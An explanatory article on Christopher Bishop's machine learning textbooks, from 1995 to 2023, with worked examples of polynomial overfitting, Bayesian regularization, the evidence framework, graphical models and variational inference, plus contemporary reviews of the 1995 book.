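# Christopher Bishop's machine learning textbooks

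## Christopher Bishop, his three textbooks and the probability theory behind them

Christopher Bishop is a British computer scientist who wrote three widely used textbooks on machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from hand-written rules. The books appeared in 1995, 2006 and 2023. Popular techniques changed a great deal over that time, but all three treat learning from data as a problem in probability.

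Bishop trained as a physicist. He took a first degree at Oxford and a doctorate in theoretical physics at Edinburgh, with a thesis on quantum field theory, then researched fusion plasmas at Culham Laboratory. His interest in machine learning began at Culham, according to *Christopher Bishop*, his Microsoft Research staff profile. He then headed the Applied Neurocomputing Centre at AEA Technology, took a chair at Aston University, where he set up the Neural Computing Research Group, and joined Microsoft in 1997. He directed Microsoft's Cambridge research laboratory from 2015 to 2022, then founded AI for Science, a group that applies machine learning to chemistry, materials and biology. As of 2026, the profile lists him as a Technical Fellow and the group's founder. Microsoft Research (2022), a page about the group updated in December 2025, names Bonnie Kruft as managing director and lists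 Bishop among the UK researchers, though some accounts call him the group's director.

### The three books

Oxford University Press published *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* in 1995. The book is about 500 pages long, and its readers were mainly graduate students and researchers working with neural networks. Bishop wrote it while he was at Aston University, and he joined Microsoft two years after it was published.

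*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, often called PRML, followed from Springer in 2006. The book's Microsoft Research web page lists 738 pages and 431 graded exercises. Bishop (2006) wrote it for advanced undergraduates and first-year PhD students, as well as researchers and practitioners. According to the preface, readers need multivariate calculus and basic linear algebra but no previous knowledge of the subject, and the book introduces probability theory from scratch.

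Bishop dedicated the 2006 book to his family, including his son Hugh, who later co-wrote *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* with him. Springer published the later book in 2023 with a 2024 copyright date. It has about 650 pages and is for both newcomers and people already working in the field.

### Ten points from a sine curve

The 2006 book opens with a toy problem that is enough to introduce most of the ideas the three books share. Bishop takes ten evenly spaced values of x between 0 and 1, computes sin(2πx) at each, and adds random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the sine wave ranges from −1 to 1. The task is to predict the target value t at a new x from the ten noisy points, without knowing the sine function. Because the data are artificial, readers can check every attempt against the true curve.

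Bishop fits the points with a polynomial of order M:

y(x, w) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, with j running from 0 to M

Here w stands for the whole list of coefficients. The usual way to choose them is least squares, which means making the following error as small as possible:

E(w) = ½ Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}²

Each term is the squared vertical gap between the curve and one data point. E is quadratic in the coefficients, so its derivatives are linear and ordinary algebra gives the best w exactly. The order M has to be chosen separately. These are the coefficients Bishop obtained for four orders, and for two more ninth-order fits that use a penalty, λ, explained below.

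| | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 9 | M = 9, ln λ = −18 | M = 9, ln λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| w₁ | | −1.27 | 7.99 | 232.37 | 4.74 | −0.05 |
| w₂ | | | −25.43 | −5,321.83 | −0.77 | −0.06 |
| w₃ | | | 17.37 | 48,568.31 | −31.97 | −0.05 |
| w₄ | | | | −231,639.30 | −3.89 | −0.03 |
| w₅ | | | | 640,042.26 | 55.28 | −0.02 |
| w₆ | | | | −1,061,800.52 | 41.32 | −0.01 |
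| w₇ | | | | 1,042,400.18 | −45.95 | −0.00 |
| w₈ | | | | −557,682.99 | −91.53 | 0.00 |
| w₉ | | | | 125,201.43 | 72.68 | 0.01 |

In the first printing, the cubic's column is headed "M = 6". This is a misprint, because the column lists four coefficients and a sixth-order polynomial has seven. Svensén and Bishop (2011) corrected the heading to M = 3 in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Errata and Additional Comments*. Their separate list for the second printing, of 2007, has no such entry, so the mistake had been fixed by then.

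The constant and the straight line miss the shape of the wave, while the cubic follows it well. The ninth-order curve passes through all ten points, so its training error is zero, but it swings wildly between them, especially near the ends of the range. Bishop then tested the fits on 100 new points generated in the same way. Orders 3 to 8 predict these points well, but order 9 predicts them very badly because it has fitted the noise in the training data, a problem called over-fitting.

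The result seems odd because every cubic is also a ninth-order polynomial with the higher coefficients set to zero. But least squares chooses the polynomial that best fits the training points, including their noise. A ninth-order polynomial has ten coefficients, so ten points give ten equations in ten unknowns, which have an exact solution whatever the noise. A training error of zero is therefore no evidence that the curve matches the sine wave.

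The large coefficients are a symptom of overfitting. The coefficients in the ninth-order column add up to the height of the curve at x = 1, where terms, some larger than a million, cancel to leave 0.26. Between the data points, nothing constrains the terms to cancel in this way.

More data reduces the ninth-order polynomial's oscillations. They are already smaller with 15 points, and with 100 the polynomial stays close to the sine curve because its ten coefficients cannot fit the noise in every point. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five or ten data points per coefficient. Bishop finds it unsatisfying to limit a model's complexity by the amount of available data, and argues that it should depend on the difficulty of the problem.

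The other remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the error:

Ẽ(w) = ½ Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The last factor, ‖w‖², is the sum of the squared coefficients, and λ sets how much it counts. Statisticians call this method ridge regression, and neural network researchers call it weight decay. With ln λ = −18 (λ ≈ 0.000000015), the coefficients of the ninth-order polynomial drop from around a million to below a hundred, and the curve looks like the sine wave again. With ln λ = 0 (λ = 1), the penalty outweighs the fit to the data, and the curve goes almost flat.

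λ now controls the model's complexity, as M did before, and its value still has to be chosen. One way is to hold back some of the data as a validation set and keep the λ that predicts it best, but this wastes scarce data. Cross-validation wastes less. It splits the data into S groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each group has been left out once. This requires S times as many training runs, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the number of settings to tune.

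### Likelihood, prior and posterior

So far the penalty is a trick that happens to work. Bishop next derives it from probability theory, which needs a few definitions, and he introduces two of them with boxes of fruit. A red box holds two apples and six oranges, and a blue box holds three apples and one orange. Someone picks the red box 40% of the time and the blue box 60% of the time, then takes out a piece of fruit at random. The probability of the red box before anyone sees the fruit, 4/10, is called the prior.

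The probability of picking an orange is (3/4 × 4/10) + (1/4 × 6/10) = 9/20, of which the red box contributes 3/4 × 4/10 = 6/20. If the fruit is an orange, the probability that it came from the red box is therefore 6/9, or 2/3. This is the posterior probability, which Bayes' theorem derives from the prior probability of 4/10.

Put the polynomial's coefficients w in place of the box and the observed data D in place of the orange, and the theorem becomes:

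p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) describes which coefficients are plausible before the data are observed, and the posterior p(w | D) describes which are plausible afterwards. The factor p(D | w) is the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data, seen as a function of w. The likelihood need not integrate to one over w, so it is not a probability distribution over w.

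Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the single w that makes the observed data most probable. Bishop shows how this can go wrong with a fair-looking coin that lands heads three times in a row. Maximum likelihood puts the probability of heads at 1, which implies that every future toss will be heads. Any reasonable prior gives a less extreme answer. If every bias of the coin is equally plausible beforehand, for instance, the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/5.

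### From least squares to averaging over curves

With these definitions Bishop goes back to the ten points. Assume that each target value equals the height of the polynomial plus Gaussian noise, independent from point to point. Write β for the precision of the noise, meaning one divided by its variance. Multiplying the probabilities of the N points together and taking the logarithm gives:

ln p(t | x, w, β) = −(β/2) Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}² + (N/2) ln β − (N/2) ln(2π)

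Only the first term contains w, and it is the least-squares error multiplied by a negative constant. The w that maximizes the likelihood therefore minimizes the squared error, so assuming Gaussian noise gives a reason to use least squares. Maximizing the likelihood also gives an estimate of the noise variance, which is the average squared gap between the curve and the data. For the ninth-order fit that average is zero, so maximum likelihood produces the wild curve and also implies that the data contain no noise.

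Now add a prior. Bishop uses a Gaussian centred on zero for each coefficient, with precision α, so that a large α means a strong presumption that coefficients are small. The posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior. Its most probable w is the one that minimizes the negative logarithm of that product, which, apart from terms without w, is:

(β/2) Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}² + (α/2)‖w‖²

Dividing this expression by β gives the earlier penalized error, with λ = α/β, so the strength of the penalty is the ratio of the prior's precision to the noise's precision. Noisier data (smaller β) or a firmer prior (larger α) makes the penalty heavier.

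With Bishop's settings, α = 0.005 and β = 11.1, the prior has a standard deviation of about 14 for each coefficient. The cubic's coefficient of −25.43 is less than two standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable. The ninth-order fit's coefficient of −1,061,800.52 is about 75,000 standard deviations from zero.

The result is still one curve, however, and Bishop is clear that choosing the most probable w does not yet amount to a Bayesian treatment. A fully Bayesian prediction uses every possible w, each weighted by its posterior probability:

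p(t | x, D) = ∫ p(t | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For this model the integral has an exact solution. The prediction at each x is a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the noise variance 1/β and a term for the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients. A prediction from a single best curve lacks this second term, which varies with x and makes the error bars wider where the data constrain the curve less.

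In this example, though, averaging leaves the centre of the prediction unchanged. The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean and peak coincide, and the average over all the curves is the same curve that the penalty with λ = α/β gave. The prior reduces the oscillations, and averaging gives the prediction a width that reflects the uncertainty about the curve. In models where the posterior is lopsided or has several peaks, averaging can also change the central prediction.

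### What the claim about over-fitting assumes

Bishop concludes in the 2006 book that over-fitting is a general property of maximum likelihood and that "by adopting a Bayesian approach, the over-fitting problem can be avoided." A Bayesian model can have far more parameters than data points, because its effective number of parameters adjusts automatically to the size of the data set.

The sine example supports this, but Bishop made it easier by fixing α and β in advance and setting β to the true noise level, which nobody knows in a real problem. Later in the book he shows how to estimate both from the training data using the evidence, which is the probability of the data after averaging over the parameters.

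The Bayesian prediction also depends heavily on the prior. As α shrinks towards zero, coefficients in the millions become plausible and λ shrinks too, until the centre of the prediction is the same wild ninth-order curve as before, though with much wider error bars. If α is as large as β, the result is the nearly flat line in the last column of the table. Bishop notes critics' complaint that people often choose priors for mathematical convenience and not because they believe them, and he accepts that a poor prior "can give poor results with high confidence". He therefore keeps cross-validation as a partial safeguard.

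The model also has to be roughly right, because the integral averages over coefficients only within one family of curves and one description of the noise. Here the noise really was Gaussian and independent, and polynomials can follow a sine wave closely. If the noise had included occasional huge errors, averaging would not have corrected the mistaken assumption that it was Gaussian.

When maximum likelihood fits a Gaussian to N numbers, its estimate of the variance is too small, averaging (N − 1)/N times the true value, because it measures the spread around the sample mean instead of the true mean. Bishop regards this kind of bias as the root of over-fitting, and he wrote in the book's first printing that the corrected estimate would arise "automatically" from a Bayesian approach. Svensén and Bishop later deleted that sentence. They explain that one choice of prior gives the corrected value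 under a common simplification, which treats the mean and the variance as independent in the posterior. With another, equally valid prior, the same simplification gives the biased estimate, and only the exact posterior removes the bias.

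## Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition (1995): neural networks as statistical models

The polynomial that Bishop fitted to the sine curve has one input and at most ten coefficients. A neural network can have hundreds of inputs and thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the early 1990s, introductory books often explained networks by comparing them to the brain, with units as neurons and weights as the connections between them. In *Neural Networks*, a paper for a conference on dependable systems, Bishop (1995) complained that this comparison offers "little guidance on how to find optimal algorithms" and even less on how to check that a finished network works correctly. The manuals for one major commercial network simulator ran to more than 800 pages, and he could find nothing in them about generalization, meaning how well a trained network predicts data it has not seen.

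Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped revive neural network research in the 1980s, wrote the foreword to *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*. He complained there that some earlier textbook authors had failed to separate the principles from the "soft and fuzzy intuitions" that led to some of the models.

Bishop wrote that he aimed for a more focused treatment in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* because successful applications need a "principled, rather than ad hoc, approach". The book concentrates on feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from inputs to outputs without looping back. It leaves out Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and reinforcement learning, a choice Hinton calls wise in his foreword.

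### Two kinds of network

The main architecture in the book is the multi-layer perceptron. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs xᵢ by weights, adds them up and passes the total through an S-shaped function g. Each output is then a weighted sum of the hidden units:

yₖ(x, w) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ g(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)

*Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1996), a handbook chapter that covers many of the same topics as the book, presents this formula as an extension of polynomial fitting. A polynomial is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input (x, x², x³ and so on). In a multi-layer perceptron, training adjusts the functions as well as their weights.

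When there are many inputs, a neural network can have far fewer parameters than a polynomial. A cubic polynomial in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients, while a perceptron with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 1,021 weights. Ten hidden units cannot reproduce every cubic, but Bishop argues that they seldom need to, because real inputs are usually correlated, so the data vary in far fewer independent ways than there are inputs.

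The other architecture, the radial basis function network, uses hidden units whose output depends on the input's distance from a centre. A typical unit computes exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖²/2σⱼ²), a bump centred on μⱼ. Training usually has two stages. The first places the bumps using the inputs alone, and the second fits the output weights. With squared error, fitting the weights is the same kind of linear problem as fitting a polynomial.

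The book's ten chapters begin with statistical pattern recognition and probability density estimation, so readers learn about Bayes' theorem and overlapping classes before any multi-layer network. The next chapters cover single-layer networks and then the two main architectures. Later chapters cover error functions, optimization algorithms, data pre-processing and generalization, and the last covers Bayesian methods.

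### Deriving the error function

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make some measure of error small. Many users simply picked squared error. Bishop derives the error from an assumption about the data, in three steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution p(t | x) for the target t at a given input x, and let the network's output set that distribution's parameters.
2. Multiply the probabilities of the N training targets together to get the likelihood.
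3. Take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, E = −Σₙ ln p(tₙ | xₙ). This is the error to minimize.

If the targets are continuous and scatter around the network's output with Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood leads to squared error, as it did for the polynomial. Training on squared error therefore amounts to assuming Gaussian noise, and that assumption can be badly wrong. Bishop gives the example of robot kinematics, where the task is to find joint angles that put the hand in a given place. Two different elbow positions may both work. A network trained on squared error tends towards their average, which may not reach the target. Bishop's remedy, from a 1994 report, was to let the network's outputs set the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians, which can have a peak at each solution.

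Class labels call for a different distribution. With two classes, let t = 1 for class 1 and t = 0 for class 2, and let the output y be the probability of class 1. The probability of a label is then yᵗ(1 − y)¹⁻ᵗ, which equals y when t = 1 and 1 − y when t = 0. The negative logarithm gives the cross-entropy error:

E = −Σₙ {tₙ ln yₙ + (1 − tₙ) ln(1 − yₙ)}

Suppose ten training patterns have the same input, and seven of them belong to class 1. The network must give all ten the same output y, so their combined error is −7 ln y − 3 ln(1 − y). At y = 0.5 this is 6.93, at y = 0.7 it is 6.11, and at y = 0.9 it is 7.65. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at y = 0.7, the fraction of these patterns in class 1. The output of a trained network can therefore be read as a class probability.

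Squared error also has its minimum at 0.7 here, because 0.7 is the average of seven ones and three zeros. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For a pattern in class 2, an output of 0.99 gives a cross-entropy of 4.6, which grows without limit as the output approaches 1, whereas the squared difference between output and target never exceeds 1.

Real data rarely contain ten identical inputs, so a network has to infer the fractions from neighbouring points. Bishop proves the result only for unlimited data and a very flexible network. For finite data, he suggests a simple check that the average of each output over the training set is close to the fraction of patterns in that class. He also warns against the then-common practice of giving a network extra training on the patterns it gets wrong. Where classes overlap, an output of 0.7 may be correct, and the extra training distorts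 it.

The S-shaped output function also follows from probability theory. If two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² and means μ₁ and μ₂, Bayes' theorem gives

P(C₁ | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where a = (μ₁ − μ₂)x/σ² + constant

This is the logistic sigmoid, which earlier authors had often justified by analogy with the firing rate of a neuron. For more than two classes, the same argument leads to the softmax function, exp(aₖ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), whose outputs are positive and sum to one. When each error function is paired with its matching output function, the derivative of the error with respect to an output unit's total input is y − t, the output minus the target. Back-propagation passes these differences backwards through the network to get the derivative for every weight. The number of operations this takes is proportional to the number of weights, rather than to its square,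 as it would be if the derivatives were computed one at a time.

Bishop uses medical screening to show why probabilities are more useful than decisions alone. Tumours are rare, so a developer might train a network on equal numbers of tumour and normal images. If only 1% of the people screened have a tumour, the network's tumour probabilities will be far too high, but the developer can correct them with Bayes' theorem without retraining. The developer divides each output by the class's share of the training set, multiplies it by the class's share of the screened population, and rescales the results to add up to one. An output of 0.9 for "tumour" becomes 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%. A clinic can then weigh that probability against the harm of missing a tumour, or send doubtful cases to a human expert.

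### The Bayesian chapter

Up to this point the method is maximum likelihood, with its tendency to over-fit. The last chapter replaces the single best set of weights with a distribution over weights. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, an Aston report, gives a shorter account of the same material. It uses the same Gaussian prior (precision α) and Gaussian noise (precision β) as the polynomial example, so the negative logarithm of the posterior has the same form, apart from constants:

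E(w) = (β/2) Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}² + (α/2)‖w‖²

For the polynomial, E was quadratic in w, so the posterior was exactly Gaussian. A multi-layer perceptron's output is not linear in its weights, and the integral over them has no exact solution. Bishop follows a method that David MacKay had published in 1992, building on image reconstruction work by Stephen Gull and John Skilling. First, train the network to find the most probable weights, w_MP. Then approximate E near that point by a quadratic:

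E(w) ≈ E(w_MP) + ½(w − w_MP)ᵀ A (w − w_MP)

The matrix A, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of E and describes how steeply the error rises in each direction. This approximation makes the posterior a Gaussian centred on w_MP with covariance A⁻¹. If the posterior is also narrow enough for the output to be roughly linear in the weights across it, the prediction at x is a Gaussian with variance

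σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. As with the polynomial, the two terms stand for the noise and the uncertainty about the weights. Bishop tried this on 30 points from a noisy sine curve, using a network with four hidden units, and the error bars widened where there was little data.

### Setting α and β without a validation set

In the polynomial example Bishop fixed α and β in advance. The evidence framework, MacKay's name for the method, estimates them from the training data. Choosing α to give the best fit would not work, because the best fit comes from a tiny α that lets the weights grow freely. The framework instead maximizes the evidence, p(D | α, β), which averages over all the weights. With the Gaussian approximation its logarithm is, for N data points and W weights,

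ln p(D | α, β) ≈ −E(w_MP) − ½ ln det A + (W/2) ln α + (N/2) ln β − (N/2) ln 2π

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the data term alone. Each λᵢ measures how strongly the data determine the weights along one direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue of A is λᵢ + α. The second and third terms then combine into a sum of ½ ln(α/(λᵢ + α)). Each term in this sum is close to zero when the data have almost no influence along that direction (λᵢ much smaller than α). When the data strongly determine the weights along that direction, the term is negative and becomes more negative as α shrinks. A small α improves the fit but makes the sum more negative, so the evidence peaks at an intermediate value.

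MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, derived the conditions that hold at the peak:

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), α = γ/Σᵢ wᵢ², β = (N − γ)/Σₙ {y(xₙ, w) − tₙ}²

The quantity γ is the effective number of parameters. Each direction in weight space adds between 0 and 1 to γ, depending on how much the data, rather than the prior, determine the weights along that direction. For a model with four weights and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the sum is as follows.

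| Eigenvalue λ | λ/(λ + α) for α = 0.01 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Effective number γ | 3.90 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

With α = 1, the four weights count as about two and a half parameters (γ ≈ 2.49). If their squares add up to 5, the next estimate of α is 2.49/5, or about 0.5. The user then retrains the network with the new α and β, recalculates γ, and repeats until the values settle. The N − γ in the formula for β generalizes the N − 1 that statisticians use when they estimate a variance around a fitted mean. Every parameter that the data determine also fits some of the noise, which makes the remaining errors look too small.

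In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay shows why it matters to count γ and not the total number of weights. In his example, four quantities have noisy measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a noise standard deviation of 1, so every λ is 1. The formulas give α = 0.124 and γ of about 3.56, and shrink the estimates slightly, to 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5. Adding four unmeasured quantities, whose eigenvalues are zero, correctly leaves γ and α unchanged. A competing method, which integrates over α first and then finds the most probable weights, in effect counts all eight quantities. Adding the unmeasured four raises its α from 0.145 to 79.2 and shrinks its estimates of the measured four to 0.04 or less in magnitude. The difference matters in practice because neural networks often have many weights that the data barely constrain. Bishop acknowledges that integrating over α is formally correct, but the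 Gaussian approximation that follows it can do more harm than fixing α at a good value.

### Where the Gaussian approximation can fail

One justification for the Gaussian approximation is a theorem that posteriors tend towards a Gaussian as the amount of data goes to infinity, but a network with many weights and few data points may be far from that limit. Bishop acknowledges that the main reason for using a Gaussian is that it greatly simplifies the mathematics.

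The posterior distribution over a network's weights also usually has many peaks, one for each local minimum of the error, and a single Gaussian covers only one of them. Bishop suggests fitting a Gaussian at each minimum found in training and averaging the networks' predictions. In principle, each network's share of the average should be proportional to the posterior probability around its peak, but that is hard to calculate accurately, so equal shares may be necessary.

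Comparing whole models is harder still. In theory, the evidence can be used to choose the number of hidden units, because a flexible network spreads its probability over many possible data sets and so assigns less to the one observed. But calculating the evidence requires the determinant of A, which is the product of its eigenvalues, so an error in one very small eigenvalue can make the result badly wrong. The formulas for α and β are much less sensitive to such errors because they depend on sums. MacKay and Hans Henrik Thodberg both found that networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test error, though Bishop calls the correlation "far from perfect".

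Monte Carlo methods avoid approximating the posterior as a Gaussian by drawing random samples of weights from it and averaging the resulting predictions. Radford Neal had made this practical for some networks, and argued that an exact Bayesian treatment removes any need to limit a network's size, even with little data. It was still difficult to tell when the sampling had run long enough.

### Reviews and a rival textbook

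Igor Aleksander, a professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College, reviewed the book in *Statistically significant* (Times Higher Education, October 1995). He judged it first-class for researchers in statistical pattern recognition and thought the Bayesian chapter was probably the most exciting. But he wanted the word "statistical" in the title, because the methods would not, for example, tell a picture of a table from one of a chair. Networks trained on labelled photographs now do this routinely. He also warned engineers that the book has little on applications and that they could expect to be "educated by it rather than advised".

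Aleksander disagreed most sharply with Hinton, who had written in the foreword that he hoped a better statistical understanding of neural networks would help explain how the brain works. Aleksander called statistical networks "just another brand X", one more case of scientists expecting their own speciality to explain the brain. He did not blame Bishop, who had made no such claim.

The Association for Computing Machinery's *Book review* welcomed the book's narrow focus. It argued that the market rewards encyclopedic textbooks that suit many different classes, at the expense of an author's own way of teaching. Bishop had avoided this by leaving out self-organizing networks, networks with feedback and fuzzy algorithms. Seven years after publication, Warren Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 4 of 7*, still called the book "clearly the single best book" on artificial neural networks,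 though he ranked it just behind one competitor for accuracy. Sarle worked for SAS, a statistical software company, which may have inclined him toward Bishop's statistical approach.

That competitor was Brian Ripley's *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks* (1996). Ripley, an Oxford statistician, had finished writing it in June 1995, so he and Bishop reached a statistical view of networks at about the same time. Ripley's book has a wider range, with only one of its ten chapters on feed-forward networks and others on decision trees, belief networks and non-parametric methods. He proves most of his results and tests the methods on real data, including measurements of crabs and diabetes records, which partly addresses Aleksander's complaint about Bishop. Bishop has over 100 exercises, while Ripley has no set problems, as Stephen Roberts noted in *Shape from statistics* (Times Higher Education,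 1997). Roberts also noted that many of Ripley's derivations are compact. Reviewers disagreed about which book was easier. Patrick Naylor, in a *Nature* review that Ripley reproduces on his *Reviews* page, recommended Ripley to newcomers and credited Bishop with depth and rigour, but Sarle found Ripley the more mathematical of the two. Ripley's own *Preface* supports Sarle's view, as it says that readers need a graduate-level knowledge of statistics to appreciate the theory fully.

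## Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning (2006): a Bayesian textbook and its use in teaching

*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* uses Bayesian methods throughout, whereas the 1995 book kept them for the last chapter. In the preface, Bishop writes that over the previous ten years these methods had "grown from a specialist niche to become mainstream", while graphical models had become a general way to describe probabilistic models. He adds that new approximate methods had made Bayesian calculations practical on many more problems. Bishop gives no figures, and he had been promoting Bayesian methods himself, but his account explains the book's plan.

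The first two chapters cover probability and the standard distributions. Chapters 3 and 4 cover linear models, first with maximum likelihood and then with Bayesian methods. Chapter 5 covers neural networks, and chapters 6 and 7 cover kernel methods, which make predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to the training inputs. Chapter 8 introduces graphical models. Most of the remaining chapters depend on hidden variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain the data. These chapters cover mixtures, approximate inference, random sampling, continuous hidden variables and sequences such as speech. The last chapter is about combining models.

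Neural networks, the subject of the whole 1995 book, take up 66 of the 676 pages before the appendices. Their chapter is still one of the longest, and Bishop reuses excerpts from the earlier book. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in the 2010s, get about two pages.

### Graphical models and the fuel gauge

A graphical model is a diagram whose nodes are random variables and whose links show how their joint distribution splits into factors. For any three variables, the rules of probability give:

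p(a, b, c) = p(a) p(b | a) p(c | a, b)

In the graph of this formula, each variable has an arrow coming from every variable it is conditioned on, so the arrows run from a to b, a to c, and b to c. The formula holds for every distribution, so a graph with all of these arrows adds no assumptions. Leaving out an arrow adds an assumption and makes the model smaller. Ten variables with ten values each need 9,999,999,999 separate numbers to describe their joint distribution. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, 819 are enough.

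Bishop's main example is a car with a battery B, a fuel tank F and an electric fuel gauge G. The battery is charged with probability 0.9, and the tank is full with probability 0.9. The two are independent, so there is no arrow between them, but both affect the gauge:

p(B, F, G) = p(B) p(F) p(G | B, F)

Even with a charged battery and a full tank, the gauge reads "empty" 20% of the time. Each number in the last column of this table is the product of the other two numbers in its row.

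| Battery and tank | Probability beforehand | Probability that the gauge then reads "empty" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, full | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| Charged, empty | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Flat, full | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Flat, empty | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.315, the overall probability of an "empty" reading. The two rows with an empty tank contribute 0.081, so an "empty" reading raises the probability that the tank is empty from 0.1 to 0.081/0.315, or about 0.257.

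Suppose the driver then finds that the battery is flat. Only the last two rows remain, and the probability of an empty tank falls to 0.009/0.081, or about 0.111. A charged battery would have raised it to 0.072/0.234, or about 0.308. The states of the battery and the fuel tank are independent until the gauge reading is known, but then become dependent because a flat battery is another explanation for the reading. This effect is called explaining away. With a flat battery, the probability of an empty tank stays slightly above 0.1 because the gauge still reads "empty" a little more often when the tank is empty.

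The order in which the variables enter the formula can also change the diagram. Bishop (2002) showed this with the same battery, fuel and gauge in lecture slides for a summer school in Leuven. If the gauge comes first, the battery and the tank both depend on it, and they also need an arrow between them because knowing the reading makes them dependent. The diagram then has three arrows instead of two but describes the same car, so an arrow does not prove that one thing causes another.

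Variables that share a cause are usually dependent until the cause is known and then become independent, the opposite of what happens with a common effect. In the sine-curve example, the polynomial's coefficients are a common cause of all the target values. Once the coefficients are known, the training data add nothing to a prediction, so a program can calculate the posterior over the coefficients and discard the data. A general test called d-separation lets readers find such independences by tracing paths through the diagram, without algebra.

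The diagram also helps with computation. Calculating the distribution of one variable in the ten-variable chain directly means summing over billions of combinations. The sum-product algorithm uses the fact that ab + ac equals a(b + c) to do the sums one link at a time, passing each result along as a "message" of ten numbers. Passing messages in both directions along the nine links takes about 1,800 multiplications and gives the distribution of every variable. Bishop returns to the algorithm in the chapter on sequences, where it reproduces the forward-backward algorithm that speech researchers used for hidden Markov models, so readers can learn one method in place of several specialized ones.

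The algorithm is exact on chains and trees. For diagrams with loops, an exact method exists but can become far too slow. Programs can instead keep passing messages around the loops, though the messages may not settle. In his slides for the chapter, Bishop says this sometimes works well and "sometimes not at all".

### Variational inference

When the posterior cannot be calculated exactly, variational inference approximates it by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. Let X be the observed data and Z everything unknown, including any parameters. The joint probability p(X, Z) is usually easy to calculate because it is a product of the factors in the diagram. The posterior is p(X, Z)/p(X), but the evidence p(X) is hard to calculate because it requires a sum over every possible Z.

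Take any distribution q(Z). It adds up to one, so averaging the constant ln p(X) over it changes nothing. Since p(X) = p(X, Z)/p(Z | X),

ln p(X) = Σ q(Z) ln [p(X, Z)/p(Z | X)]

Multiplying and dividing by q(Z) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

ln p(X) = Σ q(Z) ln [p(X, Z)/q(Z)] + Σ q(Z) ln [q(Z)/p(Z | X)]

The left-hand sum is the lower bound, L(q). The right-hand sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which measures how badly q matches the posterior. For continuous unknowns, integrals replace the sums.

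The KL divergence is never negative, so L(q) can never exceed ln p(X). The logarithm of any positive number u is at most u − 1, so the average of ln [p(Z | X)/q(Z)] over q is at most Σ p(Z | X) − Σ q(Z), which is zero. The KL divergence is minus that average. The divergence is zero only when q is the posterior.

The log evidence does not depend on q, so if a change in q raises the bound by 0.1, the KL divergence must fall by 0.1. The bound contains only q and the joint probability, so a program can bring q closer to the posterior by raising the bound, without calculating the posterior.

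The car example is small enough to check this by hand. The fuel gauge reads "empty", and the log evidence is ln 0.315, or −1.155. If q must treat the battery and the tank as independent, the program holds the tank's distribution fixed while it finds the best one for the battery, then swaps the two and repeats. At each step, the best new distribution is proportional to the exponential of the average log joint probability. Starting from 0.1 for an empty tank, the probability of a flat battery becomes 0.281, that of an empty tank becomes 0.237, and both soon settle near 0.246.

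| Choice of q | Probability of an empty tank | Lower bound | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before the reading | 0.100 | −1.345 | 0.190 |
| Best q with battery and tank independent | 0.246 | −1.180 | 0.025 |
| Exact posterior | 0.257 | −1.155 | 0 |

In every row the last two columns add up to −1.155. An approximation can be good for each variable separately and still be wrong about how they are related. The best independent q comes close to the right probability of an empty tank, but it does not capture explaining away. Finding a flat battery should lower that probability to 0.111, but under q it stays at 0.246.

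When the posterior has several peaks, a single-peaked q tends to settle on one and ignore the others, because the KL divergence from q to the posterior becomes very large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Which peak it finds can depend on where the program starts. Reversing the divergence makes q spread across all the peaks and the low-probability space between them. Gutmann's Edinburgh lecture slides, *Variational Inference and Learning I* (2018), reuse Bishop's picture comparing the two results.

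Expectation propagation, the other main approximation in the chapter, uses the reversed divergence. It replaces each factor of the posterior with a simpler one and refines the simpler factors one at a time by matching averages such as the mean and variance, though it may not converge.

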